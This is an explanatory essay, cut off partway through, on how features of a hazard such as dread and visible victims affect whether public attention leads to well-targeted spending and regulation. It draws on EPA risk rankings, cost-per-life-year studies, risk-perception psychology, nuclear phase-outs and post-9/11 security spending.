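# Which features of a hazard decide whether public attention leads to useful effort

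## What counts as useful effort against a hazard, and how can it be measured?

A hazard is something that can cause serious harm, whether or not it has done so yet. Examples include asbestos, influenza, leaking drums of chemical waste and an asteroid that has not arrived. By 1990 Americans were spending about $100 billion a year on environmental protection alone, according to *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by the science advisers of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The advisers traced that spending, and more than a dozen major federal laws, to problems such as smog, lead in children's blood and pesticide residues in food. Attention to a hazard can clearly bring money and law, but it is harder to establish whether the money goes where it does the most good. The question has become pressing for catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI systems, through misuse or loss of human control,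 cause death or disruption on a vast scale. That risk became very prominent in September 2026.

Salience here means how much attention the public, the press and politicians give a hazard at a given time. A surge is a rapid rise in money, research, staff or lawmaking after a hazard becomes salient, though sometimes no surge follows. A surge is well targeted if it goes mainly to measures that reduce the harm, and poorly targeted if it goes mainly to measures that do not. Effort is useful if it lowers the expected harm by more than the same resources would have done elsewhere. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. This test is stricter than good targeting, because a well-targeted surge can save lives and still fail it if the same resources would have saved many more elsewhere.

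Six features of a hazard may affect which outcome follows. Dread is the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and forced on people, and psychologists have built a rating scale for it. Visible victims are people whom the hazard has clearly harmed and whom reporters or campaigners can name or show. Scientific agreement is the extent to which researchers agree on the danger and its cause. An available fix is a remedy that works and that people can adopt without undue burden when the hazard gets public attention. Industry opposition is resistance from firms that stand to lose from the remedy. A constituency is an organised group that keeps pressing for action after public attention fades.

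The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives a well-known account of why attention only sometimes turns into policy. Drawing on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington, it describes three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as needing action, often because of a disaster or a worsening statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, many of which go unused for years. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. When a problem becomes urgent or the politics shift, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Change becomes likely if a "policy entrepreneur", someone willing to commit time and reputation to a proposal, can connect it to the problem while politicians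 are receptive. Even then, the available proposal may not be one that would reduce the harm.

### Four measures

The simplest measure compares spending on a hazard with the deaths or illness it causes. Analysts often measure illness in disability-adjusted life years, which Disease Control Priorities, a large survey of health measures in poorer countries, defines as a combination of years lived with disability and years lost to early death. The comparison is easy to make and reveals large mismatches, including some in disease research budgets, where lobbying is one possible cause. But a hazard with a huge toll may have no workable remedy, and past spending may be the reason another hazard's toll is small.

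Cost per life-year saved comes closer to what matters. The analyst divides the net cost of a measure by the years of life it adds. Suppose two hazards receive equal money:

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 2,000 | 100 |
| Money a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of preventing one death | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Deaths prevented a year | 200 | 2 |

Together the two programmes prevent 202 deaths for $20 million, an average of about $99,000 each. The average doesn't show that moving $5 million from B to A would save 100 lives and lose one, provided A's remedy can reach more people at the same price. If everyone within reach already has it, the next death prevented might cost far more than $50,000. The useful figure is therefore the cost of saving the next life, which may differ a good deal from the average so far.

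Real gaps can be even wider. In *Dying Too Soon* (1997), written for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank, the decision scientist Tammy Tengs compared screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia, at $236 per life-year, with controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, at $5.4 million per life-year. She calculated that $45,000 a year would screen the fifth of these babies whom doctors were not screening, and would add 192 years of life. The same sum would add about three days of life if spent on the phosphorus plants.

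A cruder test is whether the remedy fits the cause of harm, but an observer can apply it early, before the effect on deaths is known. The test requires an account of how the harm comes about and a check that the new money acts on some step in it. Counting activity is no substitute for this check. The General Accounting Office, which reports to Congress, found in *Environmental Protection* (1991) that the EPA had generally judged its programmes by measures such as the number of regulations issued, and much less by changes in the environment.

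The last measure is persistence, or whether effort continues after attention fades. The auditors' budget figures show that laws can remain in force while the money to carry them out shrinks. In constant dollars, the EPA's operating budget fell from $1.7 billion in 1979 to $1.0 billion four years later, and did not regain its old level until 1991, although the agency's responsibilities grew during the 1980s. That budget excluded grants for Superfund, the programme to clean up abandoned hazardous waste sites. The EPA expected Superfund-related costs to rise from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion by 2000. Persistence is therefore worth little on its own, since a poorly targeted programme can also last.

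### Where attention and harm part company

The best-known comparison of public concern with expert assessment came from inside the EPA. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, asked about 75 of the agency's managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems. In EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) they gave rough rankings of the problems by cancer risk, other health risks, ecological damage and damage to welfare, such as harm to materials, and did not try to add the four together. Frederick Allen, a member of the group, set the results beside opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 in EPA Journal (1987). Some of the contrasts were stark:

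| Problem | Public rank (of 15) | Experts' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Pesticides in food | 7 | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health |
| Global warming | 15 | High for ecology and welfare, low for health |

Allen reported that the agency's priorities and legal powers matched the polls better than the experts' estimates. GAO noted that a committee of 39 scientists and other specialists, which the EPA Science Advisory Board set up to review the exercise, came to a similar view of the agency's funding. GAO attributed part of the mismatch to the law. The EPA worked under about a dozen statutes with differing standards and had little freedom to move money from one problem to another. Richard Morgenstern (1987),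 in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also named bureaucratic tendencies and poor data as obstacles.

The table shows more than a difference in knowledge between the public and the experts. In the polls, 76 per cent of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, yet only 16 per cent thought toxic waste was near enough to their homes to threaten their health. They seem to have understood well that the danger was local. The experts counted harm across the whole population and, as Allen acknowledged, deliberately left out most of the other things people care about, such as whether a risk is voluntary and whether those exposed can control it.

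The comparison has another limit, which is more serious for judging useful effort. Thomas had asked for risks "given existing levels of control", so a problem could rank low because the EPA was already spending money on it. The task force recognised this possibility, and cutting that spending might push the problem back up the rankings. The rankings also left out cost and feasibility. They show that attention and remaining harm had diverged and that official priorities had followed attention, but not how many lives the next dollar would have saved if spent on the problems with the most attention or on those with the most remaining harm.

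The divergence extends beyond pollution. In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* (1991), the economist W. Kip Viscusi reviewed evidence that people overestimate small, heavily publicised risks and underestimate large, familiar ones such as heart disease. He pointed out that news coverage reports the number of bad events but not their probability. Tourists in the Middle East, for instance, wrongly thought they were more likely to die in a terrorist attack than in a car accident.

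### The 60,000 lives

Tengs had earlier led a much larger study, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). She and her colleagues collected published economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States, including vaccinations, advice to stop smoking, car safety, fire prevention and limits on benzene. They revised the estimates where they could to use common definitions. The cost per life-year saved ranged from below zero, for measures that saved more money than they cost, to $99 billion. Control of toxic substances was the least cost-effective category.

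Tengs and the risk analyst John Graham then took the 185 measures for which they had national data and estimated how widely each was used. They put existing spending at $21.4 billion a year, which saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1.23 million years of life and prevented about 60,000 more deaths a year. Graham called this gap "statistical murder" in testimony to Congress.

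Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, went back to the sources of these numbers in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She found that the EPA had never put into force 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the second study. It had never even proposed the $99 billion item, a control on chloroform from paper mills. Yet Tengs said that the study had assumed zero use for only 20 of its 185 measures, so it must have treated at least 59 unissued rules as partly in operation. Money that was not being spent on these rules could not be redirected to save lives elsewhere. Tengs replied that, according to the experts her team had interviewed, some of these controls might be in use without a rule. Heinzerling thought this implausible, because a firm that paid for such expensive controls would get few of the benefits.

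Heinzerling also objected that the calculations left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which environmental law is largely meant to prevent. They also discounted future years of life by 5 per cent a year. If a measure saves a 35-year-old who then lives to 77, the last of those years counts as about one eighth of a year. Discounting therefore greatly reduces the calculated benefit of preventing cancers that take decades to appear. Tengs defended it with the Keeler–Cretin paradox, which holds that without discounting, a planner could always do better by banking the money and saving more lives later. Heinzerling answered that the cost of saving lives may rise in the meantime, and that money spent later can't prevent an exposure that has already happened.

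The 60,000 figure fails as a criticism of regulators. Heinzerling used Tengs's own dissertation to show that over half of the potential gain was in medicine, and that less than 2 per cent would have come from reallocating the EPA's efforts within the agency. The related claim that adoption is unrelated to cost-effectiveness also looks weak for pollution rules, since agencies had often rejected the expensive ones because of their cost. The total is harder to dismiss. By Tengs's account, government regulations made up $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion, so imaginary spending on unissued rules can account for at most a fifth of the spending. Tengs and Graham did not publish enough to show how much it inflated the number of lives.

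The finding that costs vary widely holds up best, though in a weaker form. Heinzerling noticed that the data included some measures several times, and the differences between these duplicate estimates give a rough idea of the error. Two analyses of the same arsenic controls at glass plants gave $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. Two analyses of one ban on foam insulation differed twentyfold. A twentyfold gap between two different measures may therefore be due only to differences in how analysts made their estimates, but that is very unlikely to explain the gap of more than 20,000-fold between sickle cell screening and the phosphorus plants.

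Other data support this. For 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023), Benjamin Todd gathered comparisons from health, education, social policy and climate. In the large datasets, the best 2.5 per cent of measures were roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the average one. Todd thought the true advantage was smaller, and guessed that the best measurable options are usually 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the average. Even at 3 times, switching from an average measure to one of the best would achieve as much as tripling the budget.

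### Hazards with no death toll

These methods suit hazards that kill at a fairly steady rate. In a table that Aaron and Adam Wildavsky compiled for Econlib, an online economics library, floods kill 0.05 people per 100,000 each year and lightning kills 0.02. Analysts can get such rates by counting deaths. The table also gives 0.04 for the impact of a large meteorite, which has killed nobody in American history. That figure can only come from multiplying a small probability by a very large death toll. For example, an impact that killed a quarter of the population once every 625,000 years would produce it.

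Astronomers can use craters and orbits to estimate the odds of an asteroid impact. For hazards with no such record, past experience puts only a loose limit on the probability. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people and has not happened in 80 years. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, we can rule out only annual probabilities above about 3.7 per cent, so expected deaths could be anywhere from almost none to 37 million a year. A programme that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would save lives at about $54 each if the probability were at the top of that range, and at $2 billion each if it were one in a billion. More accurate figures for the programme's cost could not make up for this uncertainty about the probability.

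Comparing spending with past deaths does worse, because any spending looks excessive until the catastrophe occurs. Discounting future deaths adds another distortion. Heinzerling calculated that at 5 per cent a year, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. Success is also hard to recognise, because a year without disaster looks the same whether prevention worked or the danger was always small.

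The Wildavskys concluded that societies should rely less on anticipation, which requires knowing the harm, its probability and an effective remedy in advance, and more on resilience, meaning the wealth, knowledge and organisation to recover and learn. This advice is sound for harms that a society can survive and study, but much less useful against a hazard whose first occurrence might destroy the means of recovery. Fit and persistence remain usable for such hazards, but both then depend on expert judgement about how the harm would come about. The EPA's task force had to rely on such judgement for global warming in 1987. It had no deaths to count and ranked the problem high because of what warming could do to the entire world, while the public ranked it last in the polls Allen used.

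## Does dread send effort where the harm is?

In the polls that Frederick Allen compared with the EPA experts' rankings, people worried more about chemical waste than about the air in their homes. Psychologists already had a possible explanation. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues in Oregon questioned 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, including food colouring, skiing, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's risk of death, and others rated its benefit to society. Everyone then judged whether each item's risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be.

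They also rated every item on nine seven-point scales: whether people run the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together. Hazards that people thought involuntary, for instance, also tended to seem new and poorly understood. Factor analysis uses such overlaps to replace many scales with a few. The researcher averages the participants' ratings, calculates how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the hazards, and finds the weighted combination of scales that accounts for the most variation. A second combination, uncorrelated with the first, accounts for as much of the remaining variation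 as possible. In 1978 two such factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variation. Psychologists came to call one "dread risk" and the other "unknown risk", which covers hazards that are new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects.

Slovic extended the method to 81 hazards and described the results in *Science* in 1987. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths per year much more closely. If governments respond to public demand, this finding predicts that they will direct money and regulation at dreaded hazards even when other hazards kill more people.

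### How well the finding has held up

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans whom they had recruited online. The order in which people ranked the 30 risks had barely changed in 35 years, and two factors again covered most of the variation. The make-up of the dread factor did change. The table shows how strongly each rating correlated with it:

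| Rating | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be fatal | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| People dread it | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Kills many at once | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Involuntary | 0.03 | 0.65 |

The usual definition of dread, which includes lack of control and consent, therefore fits the newer data much better than the original data. Slovic's group had already found this broader version of dread in the 1980s.

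The 1978 link between a hazard's perceived risk and how much safer people wanted it to be did not reappear in 2013. In 1978 the correlation was 0.66 among those who had scored risks and 0.75 among those who had scored benefits. In 2013 the figures were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Dread still predicted how risky a hazard seemed, but not how much risk people would accept. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet the average answer was that their risk was about right.

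However, some of the 2013 answers are hard to believe. The same people apparently wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but accepted smoking more or less as it was. With so few participants, I think the missing correlation is as likely to come from a poor measure of what people wanted as from a real change since 1978.

In a larger replication, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 people about 24 hazards, including new ones such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared clearly in the averaged ratings. Individual participants' ratings gave them only modest support, so the replication does not support using them to predict individual opinions.

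The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had made this point for years. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimated that the model explains only about 20 per cent of the variance in raw, unaveraged data. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, so a model can fit the averages very well while predicting poorly what any one person thinks. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* called the model's apparent power a "statistical illusion" for this reason. *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, an article in Times Higher Education, put the figure at perhaps 15 per cent for people's demand for risk reduction, which is closer to political pressure than perceived risk is. Sjöberg's own model used a person's attitude to the technology, general sensitivity to risk and specific fear of the hazard, and explained 30 to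 40 per cent or more.

He also argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that researchers had measured dread badly. The wording of the 1978 scale supports his criticism. Respondents rated whether "people" greatly dread a hazard, so someone could give nuclear power the top score without fearing it.

The removal of averaging only partly explains Sjöberg's 20 per cent, though. Most studies of raw data also tried to explain why people differ rather than why hazards differ. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) separated the two changes in a study in Santiago, Chile. Each change lowered the model's explanatory power by a similar amount. Differences between hazards matter more for predicting where public effort goes, because a legislature choosing between reactor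 safety and road safety responds to something like average opinion. Sjöberg's criticism therefore doesn't rule out using the model for that purpose. But the surveys can't show that dread causes the demand for action, because the same people gave all the ratings, and people may dread a hazard because they already think it dangerous.

### What happens to probability

Experiments can get closer to cause and effect by changing how frightening an outcome is and measuring what people would pay to avoid it. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) uses such experiments to argue for "probability neglect", a tendency to focus on a terrible outcome and give little attention to how likely it is. In one of them, a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer rose from $1 when the chance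 was 1 per cent to $18 when it was 99 per cent. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a similar test with 67 Harvard law students, who stated how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer. Others read a gruesome description of the disease. Dividing the average payment by the probability gives the amount they were in effect willing to pay to prevent one case:

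| Risk | Description | Average payment | Payment per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Plain | $241 | $24 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Plain | $59 | $59 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | Gruesome | $250 | $25 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Gruesome | $212 | $212 million |

When the description was plain, students offered four times as much against a risk ten times as large, but when it was gruesome, they offered almost the same amount against both risks. The dollar values are not very reliable, because the groups had only 13 to 20 students each and students chose from fixed amounts. The smallest amount above zero was $25, so anyone who offered money against the smaller risk was implicitly paying at least $25 million per case. The contrast between the two descriptions is better evidence, since all the students chose from the same list.

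Anger can have the same effect as fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite a 1998 study by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements. Even when the risk and the consequences were identical, people felt more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it. This difference was about as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater.

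In politics, probability neglect combines with what Zeckhauser and Sunstein call action bias, a tendency to do something even when the benefits don't justify it. The bias is stronger when people can take credit for acting. An official who orders a visible precaution after a disaster gets credit for it, and one who waits will be blamed if another disaster follows. Private citizens have the same bias. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some drivers travelled long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein thought almost certainly put them in more danger.

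Most of their examples are of overreaction to small risks, but they note that people can also underreact. If dread makes people insensitive to probability, they will do too little when a dreaded event becomes much more likely.

### The deaths from leaving nuclear power

Nuclear power had the highest average dread rating of the 30 items in 2013, so its three famous accidents offer a test outside the laboratory. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a reactor partly melted down and released some radioactive material. A presidential commission expected the radiation to cause less than one additional case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the accident and the film *The China Syndrome*, released the same month, for halting the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. They say the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more damage to health.

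They give no estimate of that damage and overstate the accident's part in the decline. American orders for reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed, so dread did not start the decline. The accident made a recovery less likely, but utilities still finished dozens of reactors that were under construction in 1979.

The same difficulty affects the largest estimate of this kind. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang studied the slowdown in nuclear construction after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. They estimated how much more nuclear power countries would otherwise have built, how much air pollution it would have prevented, and how that pollution affected life expectancy. They estimate that the slowdown shortened lives by a total of about 318 million years worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.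 But American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, so the American figure depends on whether they were ready to start ordering again.

Even a large error would not reverse the comparison with the accident. A group of United Nations agencies projected in 2005 that radiation from Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. If each of them lost 40 years of life, the total would be 160,000 years, about one two-thousandth of the estimated loss from the slowdown. Besides dread, Chernobyl led within months to treaties on early warning and assistance after nuclear accidents.

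The evidence from Fukushima is stronger, because governments shut down reactors that were already running. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Japanese plant in March 2011, all of Japan's nuclear stations eventually stopped operating. Utilities burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose, more in some regions than in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used the price increases to estimate how much less electricity people consumed and how many more died in very cold weather. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which held 28 per cent of Japan's population.

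They concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident, to which they attributed about 1,230 deaths. The two estimates are too close to rank with confidence, and the abstract of the later journal version drops the comparison. But the estimate for prices leaves out most of the country and any deaths from dirtier air. Almost all the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation rather than radiation, so some of those were also caused by the response.

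Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima, although its own reactors were undamaged. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. A 2019 working paper by Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner, in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, reported the paper's estimates of 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and $8.7 billion in harm from that pollution. The published version lowered the estimated total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths.

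Avoiding a nuclear accident could in principle have justified this cost. If a severe accident in Germany would have cost €500 billion, then, setting aside the cost of nuclear waste, closing the reactors would have been worthwhile if they would otherwise have had such an accident at least once every 60 to 170 years. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile, and suggested that behavioural biases contributed to the decision. The study can't separate dread from the influence of Germany's long-established anti-nuclear movement. It does show that the surge was poorly targeted as a way of saving lives, because the coal plants that replaced the reactors people feared were killing people every year.

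### After September 11

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, many Americans stopped flying for a time, and some drove instead. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road traffic and fatal crashes over the following year with those of earlier years. He estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads because travellers avoided planes, several times the number of passengers and crew on the four hijacked flights.

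Fear may not explain all of those journeys, because new security checks also made flying slower, which gave people who were not afraid a reason to drive. Delays had a similar effect in Britain in 2000, after a train came off a broken rail at Hatfield, north of London, and killed four people. The rail industry imposed speed restrictions across the network while it checked the track, which severely disrupted the timetable. By one estimate, five more people died on the roads in the first month because passengers had switched to cars. Sunstein took this for an overreaction by individuals to a small risk. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2006), in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, replied that the passengers had responded sensibly to terrible service and that the industry had been the cautious party. Dread can therefore cause harm through the decisions of institutions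 even when the public stays calm.

Public spending on security after 2001 was far larger. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated in 2011 that the increase in American spending on homeland security had totaled more than $1 trillion over a decade. They estimated that to justify its cost, the extra spending of about $75 billion a year would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, of the size that a would-be car bomber attempted in Times Square in 2010.

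No plausible number of small plots could meet that test, but the calculation is much less conclusive for very large attacks. The same spending would also break even if it prevented one $750 billion attack every ten years. No terrorist attack had ever done that much damage, though a nuclear weapon in a city might. Mueller and Stewart's calculation therefore shows that ordinary terrorism can't justify the spending, and that any defence of it must depend on rare catastrophes and on whether the measures would stop them. Whether airport screening would do so is doubtful, since Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that numerous tests had found that it routinely missed weapons.

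They also wrote that public fear after September 11 helped cause the Iraq War, which cost far more than the attacks. They acknowledged that the war had other causes, and their paper gives no way to separate the effect of fear from the rest.

### What death counts leave out

Slovic did not conclude from his surveys that the public was simply wrong, because experts' estimates, like the EPA's rankings, tend to leave out things that laypeople count as part of risk, such as consent, who benefits from the danger and whether it could kill thousands at once. If these things matter morally, a policy that ignores them to save the most lives is also mistaken.

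Wolff examined this defence through British railways, where the case against dread looks strong. About six passengers a year were dying in train accidents, compared with some 3,500 people on the roads. When researchers asked about 1,000 people to guess the number of rail passengers killed, the average answer was 99. Britain officially valued preventing a death at about £1 million, but it had recently spent £585 million on equipment to reduce collisions after trains pass red signals, at £5 million to £20 million for each life saved. A more advanced system would cost at least £3.6 billion, or nearly £100 million for each passenger's life saved.

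Wolff argued that these figures prove the spending irrational only if its sole aim is to save lives. Some of it may be meant to reduce fear, which is itself harmful and which information campaigns rarely change. A society might also reasonably give priority to preventing deaths that result from somebody's wrongdoing. Wolff compared a derailment caused by poor maintenance with one caused by a car that bursts a tyre and skids onto the line. The number of deaths and the probability may be the same, but people will blame the railway far more for the first. Malice also makes risks harder to estimate, because nobody can reliably predict what an arsonist or a terrorist will do next. Wolff wanted people to consider these points before calling a policy irrational, but he did not say how much weight, if any, policymakers should give them.

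The main question is how much weight to give dread. British regulators already made a small allowance for it by doubling the value of preventing a death from cancer. Doing the same for train crashes would have raised the value to £2 million, but the advanced signalling system cost nearly £100 million per life saved. The system would be justified on safety grounds only if fear and blame made one death on the railway count for about as much as 100 deaths on the road. Wolff noted that most people who still argued for the system relied on its commercial benefits.

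Lack of consent is an even weaker argument in the nuclear cases. People living near a German reactor had not agreed to the risk of an accident, but the people who breathed smoke from the coal plants that replaced it had not agreed to that either. If involuntary risk deserves extra weight, both risks should get it. Reassurance is a better argument for visible airport security. Zeckhauser and Sunstein accept that reassurance has value, but add that precautions can also make people more afraid by reminding them of the danger.

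### When the worst has not happened

Catastrophic potential is the strongest part of the defence, and it matters most where past deaths don't reflect the main danger. Slovic argued that an accident can be important for what it reveals as well as for the people it harms. A train crash may kill many people without changing estimates of the risk of rail travel, because railways are familiar and have a long accident record. But a small accident in a poorly understood technology may be the first sign that experts have misjudged how likely a disaster is. Three Mile Island caused little direct harm, but it showed that equipment faults and operators' mistakes could combine to melt a reactor core. Someone who looked only at the expected cancer cases would have missed this.

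The argument justifies investigation, and perhaps precautions in the meantime. It gives much weaker support for closing undamaged German reactors after a tsunami in Japan, unless the accident exposed a fault they also had.

The evidence on probability neglect also counts against it. If people respond in much the same way to a risk of one in 100,000 and a risk of one in a million, their dread shows that they regard an outcome as terrible but gives very little information about whether it will happen. Accident records can correct this error for familiar hazards. There may be no such record when the worst case has never occurred, so dread is hardest to check in the cases where its moral justification is strongest.

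Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that, where nobody can assess the probabilities, decision-makers might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. When both options may have a catastrophic worst case, choosing between them still takes some estimate of how likely each catastrophe is, even a rough one based on expert judgement. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to rule out a meltdown may burn more coal and add to the danger of severe climate change.

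Dread also does not reliably appear when a catastrophe is possible. Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out that people tend to neglect a danger when no example of it comes readily to mind. Accidents and attacks supply such examples, and films can too, but a hazard without any of these may cause little dread, however bad its worst case.

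## What do visible victims add, and what do they distort?

Accidents make a hazard easy to picture and produce victims whom reporters can name. In 1987 the American public sent over $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) contrasts her case with how hard it is for campaigners to win support for road safety measures that would prevent future deaths. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to give more to one specific person than to many people known only as statistics.

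### Rokia and the statistics

In their first experiment, Small and colleagues approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania. Each person earned five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then read a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave figures about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and described her as facing severe hunger. People put any donation in an envelope and sealed it.

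The researchers also tried to correct the effect. Half of the participants first read a short lesson about it, with Baby Jessica as the example. These were the average gifts:

| | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people's giving more consistent only by reducing what they gave to Rokia. In a later experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. Small and colleagues therefore suspected that appeals featuring identified victims distort where aid goes but also raise more of it than any other kind of appeal. If so, removing the distortion might leave everyone worse off.

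A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found a much smaller effect. Across 41 estimates, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05. Individual gifts in the Rokia experiment typically differed from the average by about $2, so a correlation that small would mean a gap of about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 in the table. The effect looked reliable mainly in narrow circumstances, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of a single poor child. The largest study, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

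Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same estimates, allowing for journals' preference for positive results, and put the average at 0.002. Their method combines models in which the effect exists with models in which it is exactly zero. According to Replication Index, a website about research methods, this can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero. Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment, which gave them evidence that doesn't depend on that method. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and at most 0.3 per cent once sampling error is allowed for.

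The donations in that replication were hypothetical, which might have mattered. Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) used real money in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*. Participants who knew all the payoffs chose between taking 60 pence and leaving 10 for a poor child, or taking 50 and giving the child 50. Of those who saw the child's name and photograph, 91 per cent chose the generous option, compared with 93 per cent of those who did not. Nearly everyone was already generous, so identification had little room to increase giving, as the researchers acknowledged. But the effect has also failed to appear in field experiments, according to a VU Amsterdam review that Lake (2026) described for fundraisers in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*.

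A name and a face may still add a little in an appeal for one poor child, but the original experiment greatly overestimated their effect. There is better evidence for a related failing, that people do not give much more when there are more victims. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples, even found that help tends to fall as the group grows. Maier and colleagues also interpreted their results as insensitivity to the number of victims. This resembles probability neglect, except that people neglect the number of victims instead of the odds.

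These experiments compare two ways of asking for money for the same cause, when everyone already accepts that children are starving, so they don't test what matters most for policy. In politics, known deaths can also settle whether a hazard is real and who is at fault. They may therefore change what legislators do even if a photograph in a charity letter doesn't increase donations.

Visible victims can also draw resources to the wrong place. Loewenstein and Small give the example of blood donations after September 11. Few victims survived with injuries that required blood, so hospitals needed no more than before, but people donated so much that a large surplus had to be destroyed.

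### The elixir

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that it killed 71 adults and 34 children, who had taken it for illnesses ranging from gonorrhoea to a sore throat. Within a year the United States passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

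The bill that became the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 was more than four years old when the first patient died, even though the case looks like a clear example of the "tragedy narrative". *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), which studies the Act, uses that term for accounts in which a dramatic event exposes the failings of a market, the public protests, and politicians regulate.

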